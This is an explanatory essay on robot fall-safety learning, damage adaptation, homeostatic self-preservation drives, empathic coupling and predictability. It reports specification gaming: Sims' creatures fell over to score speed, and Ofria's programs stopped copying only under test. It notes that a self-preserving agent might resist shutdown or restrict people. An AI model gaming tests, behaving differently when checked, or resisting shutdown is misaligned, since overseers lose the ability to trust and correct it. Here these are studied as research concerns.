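Training a falling policy from penalties alone does not always work. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 42-kilogram humanoid covered with pads of a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens on impact. The pads provided most of the protection. The robot suffered severe hardware failures after one or two dynamic falls without them, but withstood more than 30 with them and had no visible damage. The researchers then tried to teach the robot to land on its padding, but ordinary reinforcement learning did not converge on any useful way of falling. They attribute this to the huge number of possible movements and the abruptness of contact with the ground.

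An expert put on the same padding as the robot and fell over in front of a camera. Software reconstructed the movements and fitted them to the robot's proportions. In simulation, the robot then earned reward for following them. The method worked, and in one test the real robot fell knees first onto its thicker knee pads.

Shi and colleagues and Meng and colleagues both succeeded without demonstrations, so learning without them is clearly possible. The failed attempt by Wang and colleagues is therefore better evidence that this kind of training is difficult than that it cannot work. They describe the attempt only briefly, and it is hard to know how much a different reward or more training would have helped. SafeFall needed about 280 hours of computing on graphics processors, and its designers limited each practice fall to 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds, so that the moment of impact would not be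 a small part of a long episode.

Wang and colleagues also gave the robot a bonus whenever its forearms touched the ground. A similar reward for bracing went wrong for Shi and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues report no straight-armed impacts. This is probably because the robot also had to keep close to the expert's movements, which left it less room to collect the bonus in a destructive way. Following the expert probably also limited how inventive the robot could be.

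A compromise is to show the robot only a few moments of a human fall. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) started with five recordings of people falling and getting up. They kept a few key poses from each and used reinforcement learning, with penalties for damage, to fill the gaps. They then tested how often the policy could get a real G1 robot back on its feet. It succeeded in 10 out of 10 attempts on a flat mat and 8 out of 10 on slippery plastic. HoST, an earlier policy that had learned to stand up from scratch, succeeded once on the mat and never on the plastic, although it had succeeded 99 per cent of the time on flat ground in simulation. The manufacturer's hard-coded routine succeeded 10 times on the mat and 7 times on the plastic.

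The fixed routine nearly matched the best learned policy and easily beat the other one, although these numbers are small and Xu and colleagues ran their rival's software themselves. They say the routine's weakness is that it has only one stored sequence and cannot adapt to the variety of positions in which a robot may land. Ashby's law describes this limit on fixed responses, and ten attempts on a mat may be too few to reveal it.

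### A robot that relearns to walk

All of these humanoids run frozen policies, but an older experiment shows that a robot can benefit from continuing to learn after it is damaged. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) damaged a six-legged robot that was meant to walk as fast as possible. They variously shortened one leg by half, cut the power to one leg, removed one leg, or removed two.

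The robot prepares for this with a map of different ways to walk. The map sorts gaits by the share of time that each of the robot's six feet spends on the ground. Each share can take five values, so the map has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. A search program makes random changes to stored gaits, tests the new gaits in simulation, and keeps each one if its cell is empty or if it is faster than the gait already there. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks, the map contained around 13,000 gaits.

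Once the real robot is damaged, many of the map's predictions are wrong. The robot tries a promising gait, measures its speed with a camera, and corrects the map using

μ(x) = P(x) + c(x)

where P(x) is the speed of gait x in simulation, μ(x) is its newly predicted speed, and c(x) is a correction. The correction comes from the gap between simulated and real speeds for the gaits tried so far, with similar gaits counting most. If a gait that relies on the broken leg should have reached 0.30 metres per second but reached 0.05, the predictions for similar gaits drop sharply too, while gaits that barely use the leg keep theirs. The robot next tries a gait that has a high predicted speed or about which the map is still uncertain. It stops when a gait it has tried reaches 90 per cent of the best speed the map still predicts. A gait that managed 0.21 would be good enough if the best prediction left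 were 0.23, because 90 per cent of 0.23 is 0.207.

A standard hand-designed gait moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second, but the damaged robot at only 0.03 to 0.05. After adapting, the damaged robot typically reached 0.17 to 0.24, depending on the damage. Adapting usually took about a minute and eight trials, and the robot did not need to identify what was broken.

The search also produced a gait that nobody had planned. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that the researchers were puzzled to find a successful gait in the part of the map where the feet never touch the ground. A video showed the simulated robot lying on its back and walking on its elbows.

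Cully and colleagues' robot had nothing corresponding to pain, although they compare it to an injured animal that learns which limp hurts least. They scored its gaits by speed, so a fast gait that scraped a broken leg along the floor would have counted as a success. The experiment tested recovery from damage, and nothing in it stopped the robot from damaging itself further.

The robot changes its behaviour in service by choosing from 13,000 gaits that it stored beforehand, and it updates only its estimates of their speed. With enough time, a tester could run all of the gaits in simulation before the robot left the laboratory, but could not tell which one it would choose after particular damage, or how it would move with that gait on a broken leg.

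Researchers have since tried to make the process quicker or less disruptive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor called reset-free trial and error, which also computes a map in advance but does not require returning the robot to its starting point between trials. The paper's own method returns to diagnosing the damage, but uses a learned network to do so. Trial and error suits a low, six-legged robot that can safely make eight attempts, but a humanoid could fall again with each failed attempt.

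### What training found and whom it left out

In each of these cases, people set the goal and the robot learned in training which movements served it. The cases differed considerably in how much the robot had to learn.

| Study | What training found | What people fixed | Did any measure cover harm to people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Bent arms and spread legs | Penalties and weights; range of pushes; moment of switching on the real robot | No |
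| Meng and colleagues | Landing on the torso, turning the waist, lifting the hands; early signs of a fall | Price of each body part; causes of falls; labels for the predictor; rule for handing over control | No |
| Wang and colleagues | How to fit a human's fall to the robot's body | The human's movements; the padding; bonus for forearm contact | Only indirectly, in tests of the padding |
| Cully and colleagues | The gaits, and which one suits an injury | Six numbers that describe a gait; speed as the score; rule for stopping | No |

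Wang and colleagues came closest to measuring harm to people. Padding reduced the highest pressure from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals when they pushed the robot over onto pressure-sensitive film on the floor, and from 19.4 to 8.0 when the robot's arm hit a punching bag at a fixed speed. Neither comparison involved the learned falling policy, and the researchers did not relate the pressures to human injury. Shi and colleagues measured the kinetic energy of the robot's body parts, which would matter to anyone the robot hit, but they used it to estimate damage to the robot.

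None of the four studies used stand-ins for people, like the dolls that Goswami and colleagues placed around NAO, which is a serious omission for robots this heavy. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events into twelve types of accident between people and humanoids. The most common type, with 18 events, is a robot falling onto a person. This suggests that studies of falls should measure harm to people, although the count is not an accident rate.

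A penalty for hitting people would not be enough by itself, because the falling policies of Shi and colleagues and Meng and colleagues sense only the robot's own body and could not steer away from people they cannot detect. Adding cameras without changing the reward could make things worse. A person is softer than a concrete floor, so a policy trained only to reduce the force on the robot might do better by landing on a person. This is an inference from the rewards, and neither team put people in its simulator. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) already presents a policy that uses vision to fall and get up on varied terrain.

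A robot getting up can also affect people nearby. In *ROOF*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to stand up from underneath obstacles by rewarding it for gradually reducing its overlap with whatever was above it. The real robot succeeded in 95 of 150 attempts across seven scenes, some with furniture it had not encountered in training. In one scene it got up by tipping a rigid equipment case out of the way. It sensed only its own body, so it would have had no direct way to tell the case from a person bending down to help.

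## Self-preservation as the source of a robot's goals

People chose the goal behind the G1's nine penalties. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio observe that researchers often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but don't ask whose goals they are. Living things have their own goals because they die if they fail to regulate their bodies. Man and Damasio think a machine built for an unpredictable world should also have its own goals, with self-preservation as the highest.

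Man and Damasio propose to begin by making the robot easier to damage, whereas engineers normally toughen a machine with armour or extra computing power. *Mind the matter* (Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte, 2022) quotes the passage in which they call this step "introducing vulnerability". The body would be made of soft materials full of sensors, and it would work only within a narrow range of conditions. A paper cut that would do nothing to a steel arm could damage a soft limb, but sensors in the skin could register the cut before it reached anything important. A neural network would then relate the state of the body to events around it. After a few cuts, such a robot might keep away from a rack of sheet metal even though nobody had told it that the edges were sharp.

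Man and Damasio expect self-preservation to do more than make robots careful. In their view, feelings are the mental expression of how well the body is doing, and people use them to decide what to do next. A machine that regulated itself in a similar way might acquire an equivalent. Whether it would feel anything is a hard question, but the arguments about its behaviour mostly assume only that it regulates itself.

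They also propose a safeguard for people, which they condense into two rules, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". Science News quotes two versions of the second rule. In one, the robot has to be able to know about the feelings of others, and in the other, there is an "obligatory link" between its feelings and theirs. A machine could have the knowledge without the link, and Man later helped run an experiment in which that difference decided the outcome.

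### A machine that rewired itself

Ross Ashby built an early machine of this kind, the homeostat, around 1950, and Man and Damasio use it as an illustration. It had four linked units, each with a needle that had to stay near the middle of its range. Each needle's position affected the currents to all the units, so a push on one disturbed the rest. If a needle strayed too far, a switch in its unit gave the connections new strengths, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switches kept changing the strengths until the needles settled.

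The homeostat could therefore recover from faults that Ashby had not prepared it for, such as a reversed connection, without a description of the fault or a plan for repairing it. Its four switches had 25 positions each, which gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and usually enough of them were stable for the machine to find one.

Random search becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Suppose a random setting has a one-in-two chance of keeping each variable within bounds, independently of the others. Then one setting in 16 works with four variables, but only about one in a million works with 20. Bad settings also did the homeostat no harm, since they only pushed a needle to the end of its range. A robot that tried random reflexes when a motor overheated might burn the motor out before finding one that worked. Bolles raised the same objection to trial and error in animals that face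 predators.

### Turning needs into rewards

Reinforcement learning offers a less wasteful search, but it needs a reward, and normally a designer decides what earns one. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review a method that calculates the reward from the state of the agent's body. If the body has internal quantities h₁ to hₙ, with set points h₁* to hₙ*, the simplest version defines the agent's *drive* as the distance between the two:

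d(H) = √[(h₁* − h₁)² + (h₂* − h₂)² + … + (hₙ* − hₙ)²]

The reward for an action is the amount by which the drive falls:

r = d(before) − d(after)

If a robot's energy is 30 units below its set point and its temperature is 10 above, its drive is √(30² + 10²) = 31.6. It recharges, which leaves its energy 10 below and, because charging produces heat, its temperature 15 above. The drive falls to √(10² + 15²) = 18.0, so the reward is 31.6 − 18.0 = 13.6. The reward is positive even though the robot got hotter, because the gain in energy lowered the drive more than the heat raised it.

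If the robot repeats the same recharge, adding another 20 units of energy and 5 of temperature, it ends 10 above its energy set point and 20 above its temperature set point. The drive rises to 22.4 and the reward is −4.3, so the robot is penalized for the second recharge even though nobody wrote a rule about when to stop charging.

One need can also reduce the value of meeting another. Raising energy from 30 below its set point to 10 below is worth 20 if temperature is at its own set point, but only 8.8 if temperature stays 40 above it. An overheated robot therefore gains less from recharging and has more reason to cool down first.

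The formula also prevents one kind of reward hacking. A robot that earned a fixed bonus for every recharge could drain its battery to collect the bonus again. Under the drive formula, the penalty for draining the battery is as large as the reward for recharging it later, and discounting makes that later reward worth slightly less. With a discount γ of 0.9 per step, a robot that lets its drive rise by 10 and then removes it gets −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1.

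Discounting has a second effect. If the agent eventually reaches its set points, its discounted rewards add up to

d(H₀) − (1 − γ) × [d(H₁) + γd(H₂) + γ²d(H₃) + …]

The starting drive d(H₀) is fixed, so the agent can increase the total only by keeping its later drives small. Yoshida and colleagues explain that maximising reward is therefore the same problem as minimising deviation from the set points. Suppose one agent brings its drive from 30 to 10 to 0, and another goes from 30 to 20 to 10 to 0. With γ at 0.9, the first earns 29 and the second 27.1. Without discounting, both would earn 30, so an agent would gain nothing by reducing its drive sooner.

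Because the agent minimises its total deviation over time, it may accept a larger deviation now. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, described by Yoshida and colleagues, a simulated animal heard a bell before its body was chilled. It learned to shiver at the bell, which briefly raised its temperature above the set point but reduced the total deviation once the cold arrived. An observer who did not know about the bell would have seen no reason for the animal to make itself too warm.

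### What self-regulating agents have done

*Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots* (Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis, 2018) reports tests of a homeostatic controller called CogSis on a small wheeled robot. During a training run, a simple memory linked the colour of a lamp to its effect on the robot, so that blue came to mean charging and red came to mean heat. A separate component chose which need to deal with by simulating a flock of agents moving about a virtual space with two points of attraction, one for charge and one for temperature. The strength of each attraction varied with the robot's sensor readings, and the robot acted on whichever need had drawn the flock. Because each agent also tended to follow its neighbours' heading, a brief change in the readings did not necessarily change the decision.

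In the first experiment, the robot had to warm itself under a red lamp at one end of an arena and charge under a blue lamp at the other. Stovold and colleagues compared CogSis with a version in which a fixed threshold replaced the flock. With the flock, the robot lasted the full 29 minutes in four of six runs, while with the threshold it never lasted more than 10. (The columns of their results table carry the opposite labels, but their text and statistics fit only this reading.)

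In the second experiment, the two needs conflicted because a single lamp both charged and heated the robot. The robot failed if it ran out of charge or overheated. CogSis failed in 1 of 13 runs and the thresholds in 6 of 13. A difference in survival times this large would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.03). The failure counts alone are weaker evidence (p of about 0.07, Fisher's exact test).

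The robot's charge and temperature were numbers in its software, so it was never in danger. The researchers switched off learning during the tests, and they had eased the conditions after finding that neither version survived for 2.5 minutes under the original ones. The experiment is decent evidence that one way of weighing needs beat one set of thresholds, but it is hardly any evidence about goals a robot discovers for itself, because the researchers chose the needs. For the second experiment, they reversed the controller's response to temperature, and a robot that had sought heat began to flee from it.

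*Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) describes agents that have no set points. Each agent keeps a running estimate of how probable different observations are, and it receives more reward when its current observation is more probable. It can earn reward by returning to familiar situations or by acting now to make later situations familiar.

In the falling-block game Tetris, an agent trained this way cleared rows to keep the board from filling up. After 2,000 rounds of training, it played about as well as an agent trained on the game's score, and it did not lose a game. In the shooting game Doom, the agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated two-legged robot learned to brace itself against the ground at the edge of a cliff, whereas an agent rewarded for novelty learned to jump off.

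Berseth's agents protected themselves without anyone having defined damage, which is closer to what Man and Damasio had in mind than CogSis is. But their method worked because disasters were unusual in those simulations. If a robot has been standing in 90 of its last 100 observations, standing has an estimated probability of about 0.9 and lying on the floor is surprising. If it has been lying on the floor in 90 of them, the same reward favours staying down. This is an inference from the formula, not something Berseth reports. It suggests that a designer who does not choose the set points still has to choose the robot's early experience or leave it to chance.

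### Knowing that a partner is hungry

Yoshida and Man (2024) later tested the safeguard in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*. They trained simulated agents that each had to maintain their own energy, and looked for the conditions under which one agent would feed another.

The simplest set-up copied a study of capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh. One agent, the possessor, had food, and the other, the partner, could not reach any. At each step, the possessor either ate or passed food to the partner. Energy was either high or low. A high level had a 10 per cent chance of dropping at each step unless the agent ate, and if either agent stayed low for ten steps, the simulation started again. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor, with 20 training runs for each:

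| Version | Could it observe the partner's energy? | Did the partner's state count in its own drive? | Did it learn to help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Yes, whether or not the partner was hungry |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly when the partner was hungry |

In the last two versions, the possessor's drive was D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner).

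One can almost predict the result from the formula. Yoshida and Man set the drive at −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, for high energy and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, for low energy, a difference of 2.94. If the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low, passing the food carries a 10 per cent risk that the possessor's own energy will drop, which raises its drive by an average of 0.29. Without coupling, the possessor gets no benefit to offset that increase, even if it observes the partner. With coupling, feeding the partner also lowers the possessor's drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47, so passing the food is clearly worthwhile.

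The two harder environments were a better test because the agents had more to learn. In the first, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five positions and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. In the second, both agents moved freely in two dimensions and could collect, eat and share food. An agent could no longer move if its energy fell below −0.7, on a scale from −1 to 1, and random accidents sometimes immobilised a healthy agent. An immobilised agent depended on its partner to bring food. One agent with a coupled drive fetched a pellet for its stranded partner, which could then move again. Agents without coupled drives did not help their partners in either environment.

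This matters for Man and Damasio's safeguard because a robot may know how people feel and do nothing about it. The experiments support only the "obligatory link", which people had added to the drive as a term in its formula. The possessor had no reason to feed a third agent that the formula left out. There is also no sign that genuine feeling was necessary, since the hidden layer of the possessor's network had just 16 units in the simplest set-up.

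The strength of the link also matters. At a weight of 0.5, the possessor accepted a small risk to itself for a large benefit to its partner. If passing the food had been certain to leave it hungry, it would have lost 2.94 to save 1.47, so its drive would have favoured eating. A robot will accept damage to itself to spare a person equal damage only if the weight is above 1.

Yoshida and Man gave the coupled agent's drive direct access to its partner's energy, but a robot in a house would have to infer a person's state from faces, voices or movements. If its drive rose with the distress it detected, it could lower the drive either by helping the person or by leaving the room. Yoshida and Man suggest that future agents should infer each other's states from behaviour. Experiments with such agents could test whether they avoid a distressed partner instead of helping.

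### From survival to care

Christov-Moore and colleagues think designers might not have to build in the link. In their theory, an agent would come to care for others if it shared the conditions of life in a physical body. The first condition is that the agent is part of its environment, so the world can change its sensors, its motors and even its policy. The second is that it can end up in a terminal state, after which it can never act again, and tends to drift towards such states unless it works to avoid them.

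Christov-Moore and colleagues use *empowerment*, the influence that an agent's actions have over its future, to measure how well such an agent keeps its options open. The standard definition is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice of action could carry about the state it will later observe. If each action has only one possible result, this is log₂ of the number of different states the agent can reach. A robot that can reach 16 places has an empowerment of 4 bits, and one wedged in a corner that can reach only two has 1 bit. A broken robot that can't move has only one reachable state, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

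In this theory, self-maintenance leads to care for others because other agents can widen or narrow the range of futures an agent can reach. A robot that relies on a technician for repairs has more options while the technician is healthy and able to work. Over a long enough period, according to the theory, protecting others' ability to act becomes a good way to protect one's own. Agents that coordinate reliably may also begin to treat each other as part of themselves, because the theory draws no sharp line between an agent and the parts of the world it can predict and influence.

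An agent could also gain options by restricting other agents, for example by locking a door to keep them out of its way. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it is often a poor long-term strategy because it leaves everyone more vulnerable. That seems right when the agents need each other, but it gives a robot little reason to avoid restricting a person it does not need.

They also expect mortal agents to be cautious about actions that cannot be undone. Taking the lid off a glass jar is easy to reverse, while smashing the jar is not, and an agent that had learned how irreversible actions limit its future options would avoid them. But they define a terminal state relative to the agent, so a person's permanent injury counts against an action only if it also limits the robot's own future options, or if something links the robot's future to the person's.

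The paper contains no experiments of its own and relies on other people's simulations. In one, agents maximised the variety of their future actions and states. They headed straight for food when their energy was low and explored more freely otherwise. In another with the same method, an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet could move about more. The agent had no separate reward for helping, but the states whose variety it maximised included the pet's.

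| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| An agent can learn useful behaviour from the state of its own body | Simulations |
| An agent that values future options will avoid states in which it can no longer act | Follows from the definition; simulations of a related method agree |
| An agent will help another whose state is part of its own objective | Small simulations, including those of Yoshida and Man |
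| Vulnerable agents with long horizons will come to care for others without a built-in link | Argument only |
| Shared vulnerability will make agents easier to understand and correct | Argument only |

The fourth claim is the only one that would make people safer without further engineering, but the closest test is evidence against it. In Yoshida and Man's two-dimensional environment, either agent might later need rescuing, yet uncoupled agents did not help. Christov-Moore and colleagues correctly cite these experiments as support for coupling, but if the fourth claim were true, coupling would be unnecessary.

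The experiment was not a fair test of long horizons, though. While both agents could move, each had a 0.05 per cent chance of an accident at each step, or about one every 2,000 steps. The discount was 0.99 per step, so a reward 500 steps away was worth less than 1 per cent of its full value. An agent that gives the distant future so little weight has little to gain from keeping a future rescuer alive. Repeating the experiment with a discount much closer to one and more frequent accidents would be an easy way to find out whether care can develop without coupling.

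Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist being switched off. They think powerful agents with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous, but they offer no experiment comparing the two kinds of agent.

### How much the robot discovers

Man and Damasio's phrase "organically discovered" fits some of these results. Berseth's simulated robot learned to brace itself at a cliff without being told to, and one of Yoshida and Man's agents learned to carry food to another in the same way. Yoshida and colleagues describe simulated agents that learned to move their whole bodies because they needed to reach food, although their reward did not include walking. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it reach another goal.

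Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, point out that in many agents that supposedly motivate themselves, researchers have explicitly designed the motive, for instance by deciding that novelty is good. They propose to derive curiosity and other motives from homeostasis alone, which is so far a hypothesis without experiments. Even then, they classify homeostasis as an extrinsic motivation, while Yoshida calls it intrinsic in a paper with Man from the same year. The mathematics is the same in both papers, and the disagreement is about whether a need counts as the agent's own if it comes from a body that someone else gave the agent.

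Yoshida and Man argue that homeostatic quantities are not arbitrary, because the agent cannot function without them. This would limit how freely designers can choose set points. A robot does stop working when its battery is empty, whatever its designer would prefer. But people choose the battery and what the robot can sense. A robot without a temperature sensor has no drive to stay cool, even while its motors are burning out.

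Designers also have to decide how much weight to give each need, because the drive formula adds squared units of energy to squared units of temperature. Both needs counted equally in the example where the recharge earned 13.6. If the designers had counted each unit of temperature as three, the drive would have gone from √(30² + 30²) = 42.4 to √(10² + 45²) = 46.1, and the same recharge would have earned −3.7. A robot with that weighting would learn to cool down before charging, and might develop different habits about where to work and when to rest.

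Harrison and colleagues would object that a number in a simulator is a poor substitute for a body. They argue that the material matters, and that an agent values things because its existence is actually at risk. On that view, none of these experiments has fully tested Man and Damasio's proposal, because none used a soft body that could be injured. The tolerances of such a body would depend on chemistry and wear as well as code, so designers would have less control over them and would know the robot's set points less exactly than they do now.

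With either kind of body, people can influence the later goals only indirectly. Someone who wants a warehouse robot to manage a longer shift might raise the set point for its battery from 60 to 90 per cent. The drive to recharge stops once the battery reaches 90 per cent, which is one reason to think such goals are safer than open-ended ones. But the set point does not determine how the robot keeps its battery charged. It might learn to drive more slowly, to stay near the dock and refuse distant errands, or to block the dock so that other robots cannot use it. The designer would have to watch the robot to find out which of these it had learned.

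## What it means for a robot to be predictable

A designer who raises a warehouse robot's battery set point can be fairly confident that the battery will stay charged, without knowing how the robot will keep it charged. Whether that makes the robot predictable depends on whether someone wants to predict its next action, the eventual outcome, the full range of things it might do, or how it fails. Even much simpler systems can be predictable in only some of these respects.

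| System | Next action | Outcome | Range of behaviour | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, for anyone who can see the temperature | Yes, if the heater is strong enough | Yes: heating on or off | Yes: stuck on or stuck off |
| Strong chess program | No | Yes: it beats ordinary players | Yes: the legal moves | Only partly |
| Guard dog | Roughly | Usually | Yes, from long experience of dogs | Yes: it may bite a harmless visitor |
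| Robot with 200 interacting rules | Only by working through the rules | Often not | Each response, but not every sequence | Often only afterwards |

Most opponents of a strong chess program can't predict its moves, but they can predict that it will win. Its weaknesses are harder to know in advance. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described draughts programs that could beat their own programmers but were clumsy at finishing a game. They used the same strategy throughout, although a nearly empty board calls for a different one.

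The owner of a guard dog doesn't know exactly what it will do when a stranger enters the yard. It may bark, charge or hang back. These behaviours are familiar, as is the typical mistake of treating a visitor as an intruder, so the owner can put up a fence and a warning sign without predicting what the dog will do each time.

A robot with 200 rules can be hard to predict even though anyone can read them, because the rules can combine in about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ ways. Suppose one rule sends a humanoid to its dock when the battery is low, another makes it wait while a person is within a metre, and a third turns off its warning light to save power. If a technician is working at the dock with his back turned, the robot follows all three rules exactly as written and stands behind him with its warning light off until the battery runs out and it falls over.

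### Repeatable but not foreseeable

A frozen policy is repeatable, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same commands, unless its designers have added randomness. Predicting a command, however, requires knowing it before the network calculates it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* cites a well-known result in computer science that no one can know the outcome of many programs without running them.

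The difficulty here comes from the number of possible inputs more than from that result, since a tester can run one step of a robot's policy at any time. The falling policy of Shi and colleagues takes in the position, speed and previous command of 29 joints, which makes 87 numbers before counting the body's tilt and rotation. Even if each number could only be high or low, there would be 2⁸⁷, or about 1.5 × 10²⁶, combinations. A computer that tried a billion of them per second would need nearly five billion years.

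A fixed formula can also turn a tiny difference in its input into a large difference in its output. One example is the rule "multiply x by 1 − x, then by 4", applied ten times, each time to the previous result. A starting value of 0.300 gives about 0.04, while 0.301 gives about 0.62. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same answers, but someone who knew the starting value only to two decimal places could not know which to expect. A robot's fall is similarly hard to predict when its hand might either catch the edge of a table or just miss it.

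Good balance control makes differences smaller. The policy corrects each stumble, so the robot still ends up standing after many different pushes. An observer may therefore be able to predict that it will stay on its feet, but not which steps it will take.

A robot that keeps learning loses even repeatability. Wiener explained this with game-playing programs that gave numerical weights to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. With fixed weights, a program seemed rigid to its opponents. A learning program occasionally reviewed past games and adjusted its weights to fit the games it had won. An opponent who set up the same position again could get a different reply, and a trick that had worked before might fail.

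Changes like these are not always improvements. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a robot built for research on reinforcement learning. In occasional simulated runs, its performance dropped almost to zero during learning, and the researchers saw something similar on the physical robot. The robot's body changed too. It wore holes in its feet, so the researchers gave it plastic "socks", which means that even a policy that had stopped learning would have controlled a slightly different body.

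If engineers stored every version of a robot's policy and every sensor reading, they could work out afterwards why the robot acted as it did. This would help an accident investigator more than it would help someone deciding whether to stand next to the robot, who needs to know what it will do next.

### What a bystander can tell from the movement

Bystanders usually have to judge what a robot will do from its movements alone. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes two easily confused properties of motion. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what observers who already know the goal would expect. It is *legible* if observers who do not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the beginning of the movement.

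Suppose two cups stand close together, and a robot's hand starts in front of the midpoint between them. The predictable path to the right-hand cup is a straight line, but at first an observer can't tell which cup the hand is going to. If the hand swings out to the right before turning in, its target is clear sooner, but people would not expect that path.

Dragan and Srinivasa model an observer who expects the robot to move efficiently. They define a path's predictability as exp(−C), where C is a quantity that an efficient path keeps low, such as length. The observer judges each possible goal by how well the movement so far fits an efficient route to it. The table gives a simplified calculation for the two cups, in which C increases by 1 for every 5 centimetres and only the shortest remaining route to each cup is included. The bent path passes through a point 15 centimetres to the right and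 20 centimetres forward.

| Path to the right-hand cup | Length | Predictability relative to the straight path | Observer's probability for the correct cup, 20 cm forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 41.2 cm | 100% | 71% |
| Bent outwards | 45.6 cm | 42% | 91% |

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) reports experiments that supported the prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict. In user studies for *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), exaggerated departures from the expected path made the robot's intent clearer up to a point. Beyond that, the movement confused people and they became less confident about what the robot was doing.

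A bystander needs both properties. When a robot approaches a doorway with a charging dock beside it, a person coming the other way needs to know early whether the robot is heading for the doorway or the dock. Once they know it is heading for the doorway, they also need it to go through without suddenly swinging out an arm.

Self-protection makes a robot's movements less legible because their cause may be inside the robot, where people can't see it. When a humanoid steps back from someone, it may be making room for them or relieving an overheated knee motor. The person cannot tell which, and may wrongly assume that the robot will keep giving way.

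### Why useful learners surprise people

Some unpredictability seems unavoidable if a robot is to solve problems creatively. Designers train a robot when they do not know a good solution or cannot write one down for every situation. A robot that finds solutions its designers could not find must therefore do something they did not foresee.

This is a good argument about the robot's next action, but it does not show that everything about the robot must be unpredictable. People can often check a solution that they could not have invented, and they can limit the robot's range of movements without knowing which one it will learn. Once they have seen a solution, they can also expect it, as engineers now can with the bent-arm triangle that the G1 learned in training. If the policy is frozen, many of the surprises come in the laboratory, although unfamiliar situations may still produce others. A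 robot that keeps learning can find new solutions while it is working around people.

Wiener was warning people who thought that a machine could produce nothing its makers had not put into it, and that its makers would therefore always control it. He pointed out that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, draughts programs could beat the people who had programmed them, using tactics nobody had foreseen. He accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built, but he worried that they might not understand it in time.

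A humanoid's fall is over in less than a second, too quickly for a person to intervene, but people can also intervene too late in a slow process. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. Its owner might go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener argued that if people cannot intervene effectively once a machine has started, they need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

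Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, explains how people can sometimes predict a machine's results without predicting its moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he considers a game between the chess champion Garry Kasparov and a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky is not good enough at chess to guess either player's moves, but he expects Kasparov to win. This is a real prediction because a vast number of possible final positions would prove it wrong.

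His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn, and he would make the same prediction if the journey started somewhere else. A reader argues in a comment under the post that this is not mysterious, because a thermostat works the same way. People can predict the temperature of a room without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat adjusts the heating to compensate for those changes, which keeps the temperature the same.

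Yudkowsky says the prediction depends on two conditions. He has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, and the friend has to be competent enough to get him there. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss it, the individual turns would be just as hard to predict, and the friend's knowledge of the city would make a missed flight more likely. If a robot has discovered its own goals, people may be unable to tell what those goals are, and then they couldn't predict the outcome in this way.

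Knowing the goal also helps people predict only the results that the goal covers. This matters little in chess, where nothing on the board can hurt a spectator. People in a workshop might know that a competent robot will keep its head off the floor when it falls and still not know where its elbow will land. The airport passenger similarly relies on what he knows about people, not on the destination, when he assumes that his friend will not run anyone over.

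### Surprises from evolution and training

Researchers have collected examples of unforeseen solutions for decades. Many come from digital evolution, in which a program makes varied copies of candidate designs and keeps those that do best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents 32 anecdotes selected from 90 submissions. In one from 1994, Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could move across the ground, so he scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. The search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, because falling gave them a high speed.

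Researchers can also misjudge which behaviours are possible. In one case, they disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push a small box around. The search found a way to strike the box that forced the gripper's fingers apart and left the box held firmly between them.

Tests can also give a false picture of that range. In his research on self-copying programs, Charles Ofria tried to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied faster than its parent. But the test always used the same inputs, and some programs evolved to stop copying when they received them, so they passed the test and copied quickly outside it. This happened without anyone giving the programs a goal of deceiving Ofria, because his test removed the fast copiers that did not stop.

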